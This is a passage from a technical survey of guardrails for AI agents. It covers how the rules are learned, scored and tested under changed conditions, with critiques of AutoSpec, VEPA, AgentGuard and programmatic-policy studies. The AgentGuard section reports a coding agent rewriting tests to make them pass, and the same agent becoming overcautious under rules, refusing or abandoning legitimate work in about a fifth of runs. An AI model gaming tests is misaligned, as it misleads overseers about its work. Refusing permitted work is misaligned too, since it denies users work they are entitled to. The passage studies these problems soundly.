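The last candidate is rule B, and the one above it is "A or B", which also blocks the deletion of backed-up files outside the temporary folder. The labelled examples don't distinguish the two, and AutoSpec would choose rule B because it is one rule instead of two. AutoSpec can make both edits at once because it tries bundles of edits as well as single ones. It needs bundles when fixing one kind of mistake causes the other. On the code data, limiting it to single edits lowered F1 from 0.98 to 0.72 and raised the number of rounds from 4 to 10.

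If the designer had supplied no predicate for backups, the missed hazard would stay unresolved. Ma and colleagues suggest using such unresolved cases to find where the vocabulary needs a new predicate, but that works only if someone looks at them. AutoSpec can stop while some hazards are still missed, because it stops once F1 reaches a target of 0.95, and a rule set that misses one hazard in 20 and raises no false alarms scores 0.974.

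Other systems also correct rules by broadening or narrowing them. In *Agent Gym* (2026), a language model broadens a new rule if it fails to match its intended cases and narrows it if it matches others. An expert then decides whether to approve the rule. The model may narrow a rule by adding conditions such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts. These conditions quickly remove unwanted matches, but a rule that names one vendor may capture little more than the case that prompted it.

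### What Ma and colleagues report

The code data has 191 runs. Ma and colleagues took 91 unsafe runs from RedCode-Exec, the benchmark used to test AgentSpec, with up to four from each of its 25 risk categories. They used the language model GPT-5.1-Codex to produce 100 safe runs. The robot data has 100 runs by simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe. A run counts as blocked if any rule fires at any step.

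The paper compared AutoSpec with the expert rules and three other methods: a language model that classified runs after seeing five examples of each kind, a version of AutoSpec that ranked predicates by simple coverage statistics instead of using ILP, and random edits.

| Method | Code: missed / false alarms | Code F1 | Robot: missed / false alarms | Robot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 1 / 31 | 0.698 | 35 / 0 | 0.493 |
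| Language model | 12 / 0 | 0.813 | 4 / 9 | 0.881 |
| Revision without ILP | 26 / 0 | 0.480 | 26 / 0 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 1 / 32 | 0.692 | 35 / 0 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 0 / 2 | 0.980 | 3 / 4 | 0.933 |

The expert rules were too strict for code and too lax for robots, and AutoSpec improved both. Revising the code rules without ILP made them worse. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they say ILP prevents.

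In a separate test, they learned rules from a random 70% of the runs and applied them to the other 30%. F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.957 on code and from 0.889 to 0.842 on robots.

Ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience of machine-learning systems, also compared AutoSpec's rules with the language model's explanations. They saw four runs, the correct label for each, and both methods' reasons. On a five-point scale, they gave the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and the explanations 3.45. The gaps were wider for ease of modification (4.83 against 2.73) and trust (4.80 against 2.77). The practitioners preferred AutoSpec in 101 of 120 comparisons and called the other 19 ties.

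These ratings are good evidence that engineers like working with explicit rules, but not that they could spot a bad one, since nobody asked them to look for a hazard the rules would miss.

### Checking the scores

Ma and colleagues say the scores in the table come from held-out runs that were not used for revision. This cannot be right for the robots. AutoSpec missed three unsafe runs and had a recall of 0.942, so it caught 49 of 52. Each of the other rows also adds up to 52 unsafe runs, which is the number in the whole dataset. If all 52 were in the test, AutoSpec had no unsafe runs left to learn from.

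The headline scores also match the training scores. Ma and colleagues plot F1 on the runs used for revision after each round, and the curves end at 0.980 for code and 0.933 for robots. The robot curve starts at 0.493, which is also the expert rules' score in the table reported as held-out. The simplest explanation is that the table's robot scores come from the training data.

The code results contain a different error. The counts for the other four methods imply 38 unsafe runs. If AutoSpec caught all 38 and raised two false alarms, its precision was 38/40, or 0.950, and its F1 was 0.974. The reported 0.960 and 0.980 would require 48 unsafe runs. The difference is small, but it suggests the counts and scores come from different sets of runs.

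The explanation for the failure without ILP also has a gap. Ma and colleagues say that this version fitted its training runs too closely and did worse on new ones, but the precision and recall they quote for the training runs, 1.0 and 0.316, are the same as those in the held-out table. That is what one would expect from a rule set that did poorly on both. A separate comparison, which they describe as in-sample, gives 0.203 without ILP and 0.980 with it. ILP therefore seems to help a great deal in finding rules that fit, but there is much less evidence that it helps those rules generalise.

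AgentSpec's expert-written robot rules stopped every hazardous task in their original test but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs in AutoSpec's. The two studies used the same benchmark but different tests. Wang and colleagues checked whether the robot completed a hazardous task, whereas Ma and colleagues labelled a run unsafe if, for example, the robot carried liquid near electronics or handled a fragile object too forcefully. Some of AutoSpec's gain probably comes from adapting the rules to this new definition of "unsafe", which is useful but doesn't mean that the experts had failed at their own task.

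The 70/30 scores are the strongest evidence because the revision did not use the test runs, and the numbers are consistent with this. These scores, 0.957 and 0.842, also suggest a real improvement, since they are well above the expert rules' 0.698 and 0.493. The expert rules were not learned from these labels, so their scores are fair whichever runs they were measured on. A direct comparison on the same test runs would be better.

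The code score still probably overstates how well the rules work. Ma and colleagues told the language model to produce safe runs that resembled the unsafe categories but did not trigger the security predicates. The rules consist of those predicates, so the instruction removed many of the cases that are hard for rules, such as a script that reads a credential for a good reason, even though Ma and colleagues present the resemblance as a hard test for false alarms. Some hard cases remained, since the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms. Safe runs in ordinary work are not filtered this way. The robot score of 0.842 is probably the better guide, because the same model produced both the safe and the unsafe robot runs.

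### Building, selecting and testing

Three separate sets of cases would have made some of these problems easier to avoid. The learner builds candidate rules from the first set. The designer uses the second to choose between candidates and decide things such as when to stop, then uses the third only once, to test the final rule.

The cases used to choose a rule set need to be separate from those used to test it, because the best of many candidates will look better than it is. AutoSpec scored 600 candidate rule sets on the robot data. Suppose each of 600 candidates would miss 20% of hazards in the long run, and the designer tries them all on 18 unsafe runs. Each candidate has a 1.8% chance (0.8¹⁸) of catching all 18, so about 11 of the 600 would appear perfect even though they would miss one hazard in five in the long run.

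The owner can spoil a test set, just as a program can, by reading the test failures and then asking for a predicate that would fix them. Those cases have then become building data, and she needs new ones for the next test. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes guardrails written as small programs that are carried from one round to the next and independently audited. An audit is most useful when the auditor has cases that the builder never used.

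Fifty recorded hazards may be too few to split into three sets. The designer can instead divide the cases into, say, ten parts and hold out each part in turn, using the other nine to build and select a rule. Every case is used once to test a rule that was built and selected without it. The result estimates how well the procedure works, and the designer can then run the procedure on all the data to get the rule that goes into use.

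### Keeping related cases together

A random split can put near-copies of the same case in both the training and test sets. AutoSpec's code data has up to four unsafe runs per risk category. If a run from a category of four is in the 30% test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is about 97%. The test therefore almost always measures how the rules handle new instances of familiar hazards rather than unfamiliar hazards.

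*AgentGuard* splits its data by task before building any rules. Its 642 recorded failures come from 382 tasks, so a random split of the failures would often have put the same task in both the rule-building and test sets. The method derived 15 plain-language rules from 282 of the tasks, and its developers, Dai and Wang, tested the rules on the other 100. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on each test task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as rewriting a test to make it pass, was 69.0% without the rules and 26.7% with them.

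The rules also made the agent too cautious. It refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them. Even so, the share of runs in which it did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, and this may have affected their judgement. All the test runs used the same software project, and each task contained a step designed to cause trouble, so the results may not carry over to other projects or to everyday work.

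Repeated runs of a task are not independent evidence. Dai and Wang resampled whole tasks, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 52 percentage points for the fall in abnormal behaviour. Treating their 300 runs per condition as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 35 to 50 points. The conclusion is the same either way, but the difference could matter in a smaller study.

A harder test leaves out an entire type of hazard. For AutoSpec's code data, this would mean learning the rules from 24 of the 25 categories and testing them on the remaining one. AutoSpec took about 20 seconds to learn its code rules, so doing this for every category would take less than nine minutes. Many of the rules would probably fail. There is no reason to expect a branch that recognises credential theft to catch a script that fills up a disk, and the AgentSpec baseline has roughly one rule per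 category. Someone deploying the rules could still use the results to see which hazards are covered only because the data included examples of them.

The designer should group the cases according to the claim they want to make. To claim that a rule works for new employees, they should hold out every action by some of the employees. To claim that it will work next month, they should train on older actions and test on more recent ones.

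### Testing each batch before learning from it

Rules that keep changing need to be retested as they change. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies its current rules to each new batch of actions before the labels are revealed, then learns from that batch. Because each case is used for testing before it is used for training, no rule is tested on a case that helped to produce it.

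VEPA also measures the damage that revision can do separately from the repairs. A language model proposes edits, and a program rejects any edit that would leave one rule allowing an action and another refusing it. For each remaining candidate, VEPA measures the percentage of recent mistakes it repairs and the percentage of previously correct decisions it preserves. It then picks the candidate for which the lower of the two percentages is highest. For example, if one candidate repairs 90% of the mistakes but preserves only 70% of the correct decisions, and another repairs 75% and preserves 95%, VEPA picks the second, because 75% is higher than 70%. AutoSpec's F1 combines repairs and damage in one number, so a round that fixes three mistakes and causes two new ones counts as progress.

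On two benchmarks of agent safety, VEPA's final F1 was 0.81 and 0.76, compared with 0.79 and 0.67 for the best rival method. In a test that mixed three benchmarks, removing the check for conflicting rules lowered F1 by 0.13. Keeping only the latest candidate in each search, instead of a varied collection, lowered it by 0.04. When Nguyen and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels used for learning, F1 was about 0.81 instead of 0.86. VEPA also gives new rules no authority until enough evidence supports them, which added about 0.03 to F1.

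The two headline scores cover only the actions to which one of VEPA's active rules applied, about 80% of the total on one benchmark and 88% on the other. The rival methods were scored on the same actions, but VEPA's rules in effect determined which actions those were. VEPA also led in a fairer comparison that sent the remaining actions to a language model and counted all of them. Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the actions before dividing them into batches, which makes each batch resemble the earlier ones. In real use, later hazards may differ more from earlier ones.

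### How many misses a clean test allows

A test with no misses does not establish that the rule never misses. If a rule misses a fraction p of hazards, the probability that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AutoSpec's code table has n = 38, so p, the upper limit on the miss rate, is 7.6%. Even if those 38 runs had been properly held out, a perfect result would have been compatible with missing about one hazard in 13. To bring the limit down to 1%, the rule would have to catch 299 hazards in a row.

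By the same reasoning, when there are some misses, the exact upper limit is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 5%. Ma and colleagues do not give the counts for their 70/30 test, but the reported precision and recall and the test set sizes suggest two misses in 24 unsafe code runs and two in 18 unsafe robot runs.

| Test | Missed | Observed miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
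|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec, code table | 0 of 38 | 0% | 7.6% |
| AutoSpec, 70/30 code test | 2 of 24 (inferred) | 8% | 24% |
| AutoSpec, 70/30 robot test | 2 of 18 (inferred) | 11% | 31% |
| World2Rules, runway incursions | 5 of 44 | 11% | 22% |

Based on the 70/30 test, the revised code rules could miss almost a quarter of hazards, which is hard to tell from an F1 of 0.957. The true upper limits on the miss rate are probably higher, because the formula assumes independent cases, and several runs from one risk category are not.

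The share of alarms that are false needs a separate calculation because it depends on how common hazards are. Roughly half the runs in AutoSpec's data are unsafe. In the 70/30 robot test, the rules seem to have flagged 16 of 18 unsafe runs and 4 of 12 safe ones, which gives a precision of 0.80. If only one run in a hundred were unsafe, then in every 1,000 runs the same rules would catch about 9 of the 10 unsafe runs and raise 330 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real. A designer should therefore report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, set a limit for each, and calculate precision for the setting where the rules will be used.

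### A random split cannot separate rules A and B

Suppose the owner of the office computer divides her eight actions at random. The program learns from d1, d2, d5 and r1, and she tests the result on d3, d4, d6 and r2.

| Test action | Label | Rule A | Rule B | List of d1 and d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3: delete a scanned contract | unsafe | block | block | allow |
| d4: delete the server settings | unsafe | block | block | allow |
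| d6: delete a copy of an old log | safe | allow | allow | allow |
| r2: read the price list's neighbour, the staff rota | safe | allow | allow | allow |

The list fails the test because it misses both hazards, while Rules A and B get everything right. The folder and backup columns happen to be identical in all eight rows, so both rules would pass however she divided the actions, even if she held out a whole type of action.

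More data from the same office may not help much. If one deletion in a hundred breaks the link between folder and backup, a random test set of 30 deletions has only a 26% chance of containing such a case. She would need about 300 to be 95% sure of getting one, and one mistake in 300 would hardly change rule A's score. She would learn more from two deletions chosen because the rules disagree about them than from any of these tests.

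## Testing under changed conditions

The owner of the office computer would learn more by testing her rule in a second office, where the staff back up different folders. Rule A (block deletions outside the temporary folder) and rule B (block deletions of files with no backup) would soon disagree there. This is a changed-condition test, a held-out test whose cases differ from the training cases in a known way.

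Researchers have often expected symbolic rules to pass such tests more easily than neural networks, because a short rule can encode few accidental details of its training cases. Most of the evidence concerns programmatic policies, which are controllers written as short programs in a restricted language. This evidence is indirect, because a policy chooses an agent's actions and a safety rule only filters them. But researchers have tested these policies on unfamiliar race tracks, larger grids and tighter parking spaces, which are bigger changes than those in the tests of AutoSpec or AgentGuard.

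### Programs that imitate a neural driver

An early method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), writes programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Searching directly for a program that drives well is hard, because a small edit can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had the program imitate a neural network that could already drive:

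1. Train a neural driver by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward.
2. Record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
3. List short programs that the language permits, and adjust the numbers in each until its actions are close to the neural driver's.
4. Let the best program drive, work out what the neural driver would have done in each situation the program reached, and add these cases to the record. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops rising.

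Without step 4, no program finished a lap, because the programs had no examples of how to recover after drifting off the neural driver's line. No program finished without a hand-written outline either. The outline permits only programs that switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that react to the gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the gap. Much of the success therefore came from this restriction on the form of the programs.

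The acceleration program that NDPS found reads only two of the 29 sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 (on the sensor's own scale) when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. On the two training tracks, the programs took 13% and 45% longer per lap than the neural drivers, but they also finished four new tracks on which the neural drivers crashed.

A follow-up method, PROPEL, uses a program and a network to improve each other. It starts from a simple hand-written controller π and trains a network f to correct it, so the car follows π(s) + λf(s) in situation s, where λ is a small number. It then searches for a new program that imitates this combination, and repeats. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) trained drivers on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four. On 10 of the 20 pairs of training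 and test tracks, the programs finished at least half of the 25 runs on each, while the neural drivers did so on two pairs. Programs trained on the two easiest tracks crashed on all three harder ones.

This comparison overstates the programs' advantage, because most of the neural drivers trained on the two hardest tracks had not learned to finish even their training track. Without the pairs that start from those tracks, the programs succeeded on 5 of 12 pairs and the neural drivers on 2 of 12.

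### Programs for grids and parking spaces

LEAPS, a third method, needs no neural policy to imitate. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021). They generated 50,000 random programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. They used 35,000 of these to train a network that converts a program into a list of numbers and back, so that similar lists give programs with similar behaviour. For a new task, LEAPS samples many lists, converts them into programs, runs the programs, and samples again around the lists whose programs scored best.

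Trivedi and colleagues trained policies on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and then tested them on 100×100 grids. On climbing stairs and escaping a maze, the LEAPS programs kept a perfect score of 1.00, while no neural policy scored above 0.04. The main text reports these two tasks, but an appendix adds three more, and the programs' scores fell sharply on two of those.

Other researchers write the policy as a state machine, which has a few modes and conditions for switching between them. To leave a tight parking space, a machine might drive forward and left until the car in front is too close, then backward and right, repeating this until the way is clear. The same machine can leave a tighter space by repeating the loop more times. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, call this ability to handle any number of repetitions inductive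 generalisation. Their method alternates between a "teacher", which looks for sequences of actions that work and that a state machine could reproduce, and a "student", which fits a machine to them.

Inala and colleagues reported that their state machines generalised in this way and that neural networks did not. In *Program Machine Policy*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) accept that state machines extend to long tasks, but add that they are hard to scale to diverse and complex behaviour.

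### Retesting the neural policies

In the early experiments, the programs and neural networks being compared differed in more than form. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) returned to the same tasks and changed how the networks were trained. They argue that programs do have a real advantage, but that the usual tests are too easy to show where.

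In TORCS they suspected that the programs had transferred because they drove more slowly. The original reward at each moment was

β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, d is its distance from the centre line, and β = 1. Every term contains V, so going faster pays whenever β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. For a car pointing straight ahead, that means whenever |d| is below β. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered β to 0.5, which makes speed costly at half the distance from the centre.

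| Track | NDPS program | Original neural driver | Neural driver with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Of the 13 cautious drivers that had learned the first track, 76% also completed G-Track-2 and 69% completed E-Road. Only the reward had changed, not the form of the policy. However, these percentages exclude networks that failed in training. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 networks on G-Track-1, of which only 13 learned to finish a lap, and 15 on Aalborg, of which only four did. A designer can discard the failures after testing them on the training track, so they are wasted training more than a danger. But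 four successes out of four are weak evidence, compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 53%.

The Karel experiments used a small network that received the same local readings as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can have the same surroundings as one going down.

| Task | LEAPS: training size → 100×100 | Small network: training size → 100×100 |
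|---|---|---|
| Climb the stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape the maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Add to each marker in a row (TopOff) | 0.81 → 0.21 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Deal with all four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from every cell (Harvester) | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The network kept a perfect score on four of the five tasks. Rajabpour and colleagues helped it by tuning its training settings over a wide range and, on three tasks, training it from every possible starting position. They chose the settings by training scores, not by scores on the large grids, so the comparison is still fair evidence that a network can transfer, though not that an untuned one usually will.

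Its poor result on Harvester is partly due to the test's limit of 10,000 actions. A 100×100 grid has 98×98 = 9,604 cells inside its outer wall, and each marker takes one action to collect and usually another to reach the next cell. If the score is the share of markers collected, even a perfect policy could not have scored much above 0.52. The limit still does not explain most of the fall to 0.04.

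The results for parking were less clear. The gap between the parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies, and tried each from 100 starting positions in both settings.

| | State machines | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
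| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in the test | 16% | 18% |

The neural policies had a slightly higher average success rate in the test, but that average includes policies that had failed in training, which a designer would discard. Discarding them leaves two state machines and six neural policies. Both state machines solved every test start, and none of the six neural policies solved them all. If all eight had been equally likely to transfer, the chance that the two successful policies would both be state machines is 1 in 28. This is the best evidence in the paper for the symbolic form, though it rests on only two machines, and the other 28 of the 30 attempts to learn one had failed.

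Finally, Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works and a policy has to remember where it has been. They trained a network with memory on 20×20 mazes, and it reached the goal in about 9% of runs at that size and 11% at 100×100. To find a program, they used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, which examines all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on, using a queue to track what to examine next. The program solved every test maze at both sizes.

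Breadth-first search works on a maze of any size, but it assumes the agent can jump between cells that may be far apart. The program could do this because it had the full map and the goal's position, and worked out a route before moving. A robot that senses only its surroundings would have to walk back and forth between those cells. The test therefore compared a program that had a map with a network that did not. It was also a single run, and the language model's training data presumably included this textbook algorithm.

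### Fewer inputs

One explanation for transfer is that a policy can't rely on a coincidence in an input it never receives. In Karel, the programs and the small network received four yes-or-no readings: whether the way was clear in front, to the left and to the right, and whether there was a marker underfoot. The network also received its last action, one of five, so after its first move it could receive at most 2⁴ × 5 = 80 different inputs, and a table of 80 rows could list its whole behaviour. None of the inputs depends on the size of the grid, so moving to a 100×100 grid changed little for the network except how long the task took.

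Sparse inputs were not enough by themselves. One of Trivedi and colleagues' original networks had the same local readings and a memory, but scored only 0.04 in the large maze. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network, added the last action to its inputs and tuned the training at the same time, so their results do not show how much each change contributed.

Having more sensors doesn't necessarily help a driver cope when some are blocked. In the NDPS study, Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors half the time. On the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the neural driver, which had 27 other sensors, drove only 21 metres.

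The lesson for safety rules is to leave out inputs that could not matter to anyone's reasons, such as a file's serial number, but someone has to know which inputs those are. In the office example, removing the folder predicate leads the learner to rule B, while removing the backup predicate leads it to rule A. What a neural classifier learns would also depend on which inputs are left out.

### Weaker optimisation

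Programs may also transfer better than neural networks because the search for them is worse at optimising performance on the training tracks. A neural driver can learn to take every bend of its training track at the highest speed that bend allows, which is of little use on other tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would stop transferring if the search could fit them to the training tracks as closely as neural networks are fitted.

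They did not test this conjecture, but the PROPEL experiments offer weak evidence for it. Verma and colleagues also ran PROPEL with decision trees in place of programs. The trees had faster laps than the programs on all five training tracks but transferred less well. The conjecture predicts this, although trees and programs also differ in what they can express.

However, a program found by a weak search may still fail to transfer. On Harvester, LEAPS failed to find the nested loops that the task needs and returned a plain list of actions, which scored 0.45 on the small grid and 0 on the large one. That list resembles rule C, which lists the four unsafe deletions. A safety rule that fits its examples badly may be missing hazards.

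The quality of the search is now improving. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) study methods that train a weighted mixture of many programs, which can change smoothly, and then keep only the most probable program. In one robot task, performance dropped sharply when the other programs were discarded and did not recover with further training. DiPRL adds a penalty on the mixture's entropy H, which measures how widely the weight is spread. The final step then discards at most 1 − e^(−H) of the weight, or about 9.5% when H = 0.1. Hu and colleagues report programs that perform about as well as neural policies. Running such programs on unfamiliar tracks would be a good test of Rajabpour and colleagues' conjecture.

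Someone who upgrades the search that produces a safety rule should repeat the changed-condition tests, even if the score on the examples has gone up. They should also run the tests on the exact rule that will be used, because a result for a version with soft weights or truth values between 0 and 1 may not hold once the program rounds them to yes or no.

### Cautious behaviour

Careful driving works on more tracks than fast driving does. PROPEL's hand-written starting controller never crashed on any of the five tracks, but it took 313 seconds to lap the easiest one, compared with 94 for the program that PROPEL learned there. The NDPS programs also steered more gently than the neural drivers, with less than a third of the variation.

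Slow driving does not fully explain success on new tracks. The NDPS program lapped G-Track-1 in 1:01, 16 seconds faster than the average cautious network, and still finished both new tracks in all three runs. Gentle steering or the small number of sensors may also have helped.

A more cautious guardrail blocks more actions. Suppose the second office produces 100 deletions. Seventy are of files outside the temporary folder, 40 with no backup and 30 with one. The other 30 are of files inside it, 10 with no backup and 20 with one. The owner still objects only to the 50 deletions of files with no backup.

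| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A: outside the temporary folder | 10 | 30 |
| B: no backup | 0 | 0 |
| Whatever A or B blocks | 0 | 30 |
| Every deletion | 0 | 50 |

Three of the four rules miss no hazards, and one of those three just bans deletion. A tester who reported only missed hazards would conclude that all three had transferred equally well. To test whether a logical rule transfers better than a neural filter, the tester should set both to the same false-alarm rate on the original cases, then measure missed hazards and false alarms under the new conditions.

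Caution can still be sensible. Lowering β is much like raising the weight on missed hazards in a rule's cost function, and a designer can do either without changing the form of the policy or rule. But the wider margin blocks more work, and the owner may not need it if she can find out which condition she meant.

### Structure that matches the task

In the remaining explanation, the symbolic form contributes most to generalisation. Some tasks require repeating a step an unknown number of times, which a loop expresses exactly. The LEAPS program for climbing stairs repeats a short sequence of moves until it reaches the marker, so it works equally well on a longer staircase.

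A learner may not use loops well even when its language includes them. A short loop along the row would have solved TopOff on a grid of any size. LEAPS instead found a program that performs the action three times, because the training rows contained three markers on average. The program was easy to read, but the number three was a coincidence of the training grids. A safety rule could fail in the same way if it allowed up to three deletions per command only because no safe example contained more.

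Program structure was not clearly responsible for the results in TORCS either. When Verma and colleagues removed every "if" from the language, the program's lap time on the easier training track rose from 61.56 to 61.60 seconds. They did not test the simpler program on new tracks.

Networks can also have matching structure. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) describes training graph neural networks on planning problems such as stacking blocks. These networks apply the same calculation to every object and relation, however many there are. The inputs were logical atoms of the kind that ILP uses. The resulting policies generalised almost as well as those from symbolic search methods. They fell short because such networks cannot express some relations and because the reward was for the shortest possible plan. There are simple strategies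 for stacking any number of blocks, but finding the shortest plan every time is intractable, so a policy that has to be optimal can't also be general. Adding predicates dealt with the missing relations, and changing the objective dealt with the demand for optimal plans, much as a different reward had helped in TORCS.

Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026), in *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, use tasks that form a numbered series, such as moving a tower one block at a time. Their method learns a formula that turns the network for one task into the network for the next. On tasks it had not trained on, it did about six times as well as the previous method of this kind and three times as well as the best of four other baselines. However, the training tasks always included the first and last in the series, so the results show only that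 the formula works between familiar tasks. The LEAPS and parking tests were harder because they went beyond the training range. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) studies a different kind of transfer, that of code for learning algorithms, and reports that three programs evolved on single movement tasks improved results on six or seven of eight others.

For safety rules, structure matters most when the number of things involved can grow. The clause `unsafe(X) :- deletes(X,F), not has_backup(F)` covers a command that deletes ten files even if no training command deleted more than two, because F can stand for any of them. A classifier with one column for the first file and another for the second cannot represent a third. But a network that checks each file separately and blocks the command if any file fails would also handle ten files. Rules A and B have the same structure, so structure is no reason to expect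 the learner to pick the right one.

### Choosing which condition to change

The Karel results also show that a change that looks large can test very little. A 100×100 grid has about 70 times the area of a 12×12 one, but the small network still received the same few kinds of input. The owner of the office computer could make a similar mistake by testing her rule on a server with a hundred times as many files. If that server backs up only its temporary folder, rules A and B will agree on every file.

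She can plan a more useful test by asking, for each condition in the learned rule, what could change without affecting her reason for objecting. The table starts from an office that backs up only its temporary folder.

| Change | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred times as many files, same backup schedule | no new errors | no new errors |
| Backups of the temporary folder stop | misses hazards | no new errors |
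| Backups extend to every folder | raises false alarms | no new errors |
| Backup files exist but nobody can restore them | misses hazards in the temporary folder | misses hazards in the temporary folder |
| The agent gets a tool that overwrites files | misses hazards | misses hazards |

The second and third changes reveal the flaw in rule A. She can test them without waiting for them to happen by copying a few files to a test folder, switching their backups on or off, and seeing what each rule blocks. The last two changes matter even if she has already chosen rule B. In the fourth, rule B misses the same hazards as rule A, because both still allow every deletion in the temporary folder.

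## Reading, checking and editing a learned rule

The owner of the office computer has to read her rule to learn which conditions it contains before she can plan a changed-condition test. Reading can also reveal a fault that went unnoticed because test scores were good, as happened with agents trained to play the video game Pong.

### The wrong paddle

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The first to 21 points wins, so an agent's score (its points minus its opponent's) runs from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose each move in three stages:

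1. A program lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance from a paddle to the ball.
3. A decision tree tests these quantities one at a time and picks a move.

A person can therefore look up what every quantity in the tree means. When the researchers traced the tree's path for one moment of a game, they found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball, yet agents of this kind averaged 17.2 points. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, and the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated across 100,000 frames. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

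Neural agents that played from the screen image had the same fault, but it was harder to see because importance maps don't show how the network uses each object. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, and they marked the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. When the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, both kinds of agent did no better than random play.

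To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents. The new agents averaged 17.5 on the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. The original agents had averaged 17.2, so nobody could have told from the scores which agents were watching the ball. The original agents had used the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball, much as the temporary folder is a proxy for having a backup.

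### When the opponent stands still

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed the opponent's behaviour instead of hiding the opponent. They overwrote part of the game's memory so that the opponent stood still after each return until the agent had hit the ball back. A neural agent trained on the normal game with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 16.0 on that game but −12.6 on the altered one. An agent trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the game could be learned. A few human players scored about the same on both versions, with −13.7 on the normal game and −12.2 on the altered one.

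Training an agent on the altered game is an important control. The same researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from the game Kangaroo, and PPO agents scored 0 on this version whether they had trained on it or on the normal one. The normally trained agents' score of 0 is therefore weak evidence that they had learned a shortcut.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested more methods on 17 Atari games, mostly with changes meant to make the games easier. Against the Pong opponent that stands still, scores fell from 18 to −15 for agents trained with PPO and from 19 to −15 for those trained with DQN, another common method. With a third method, IMPALA, they fell only from 9 to 6. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. Agents trained with four of the six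 methods had made between 27 and 34 crossings in the original game but made less than one in the altered version. About 130 people also played 15 of the games, and on average they did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of them.

The agents with readable trees had the smallest drop in performance, about 20% overall, although they still did badly after many changes to how a game works. The 15 games include Kangaroo without its dangers, so not every drop is a sign that an agent relied on a shortcut.

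It would be easy to conclude that symbolic inputs protect an agent from shortcuts. In Pong they did not. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO networks on different versions of the same scene:

| What the network receives | Normal game | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
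| The image with the background blacked out | 21 | 20 | 21 |
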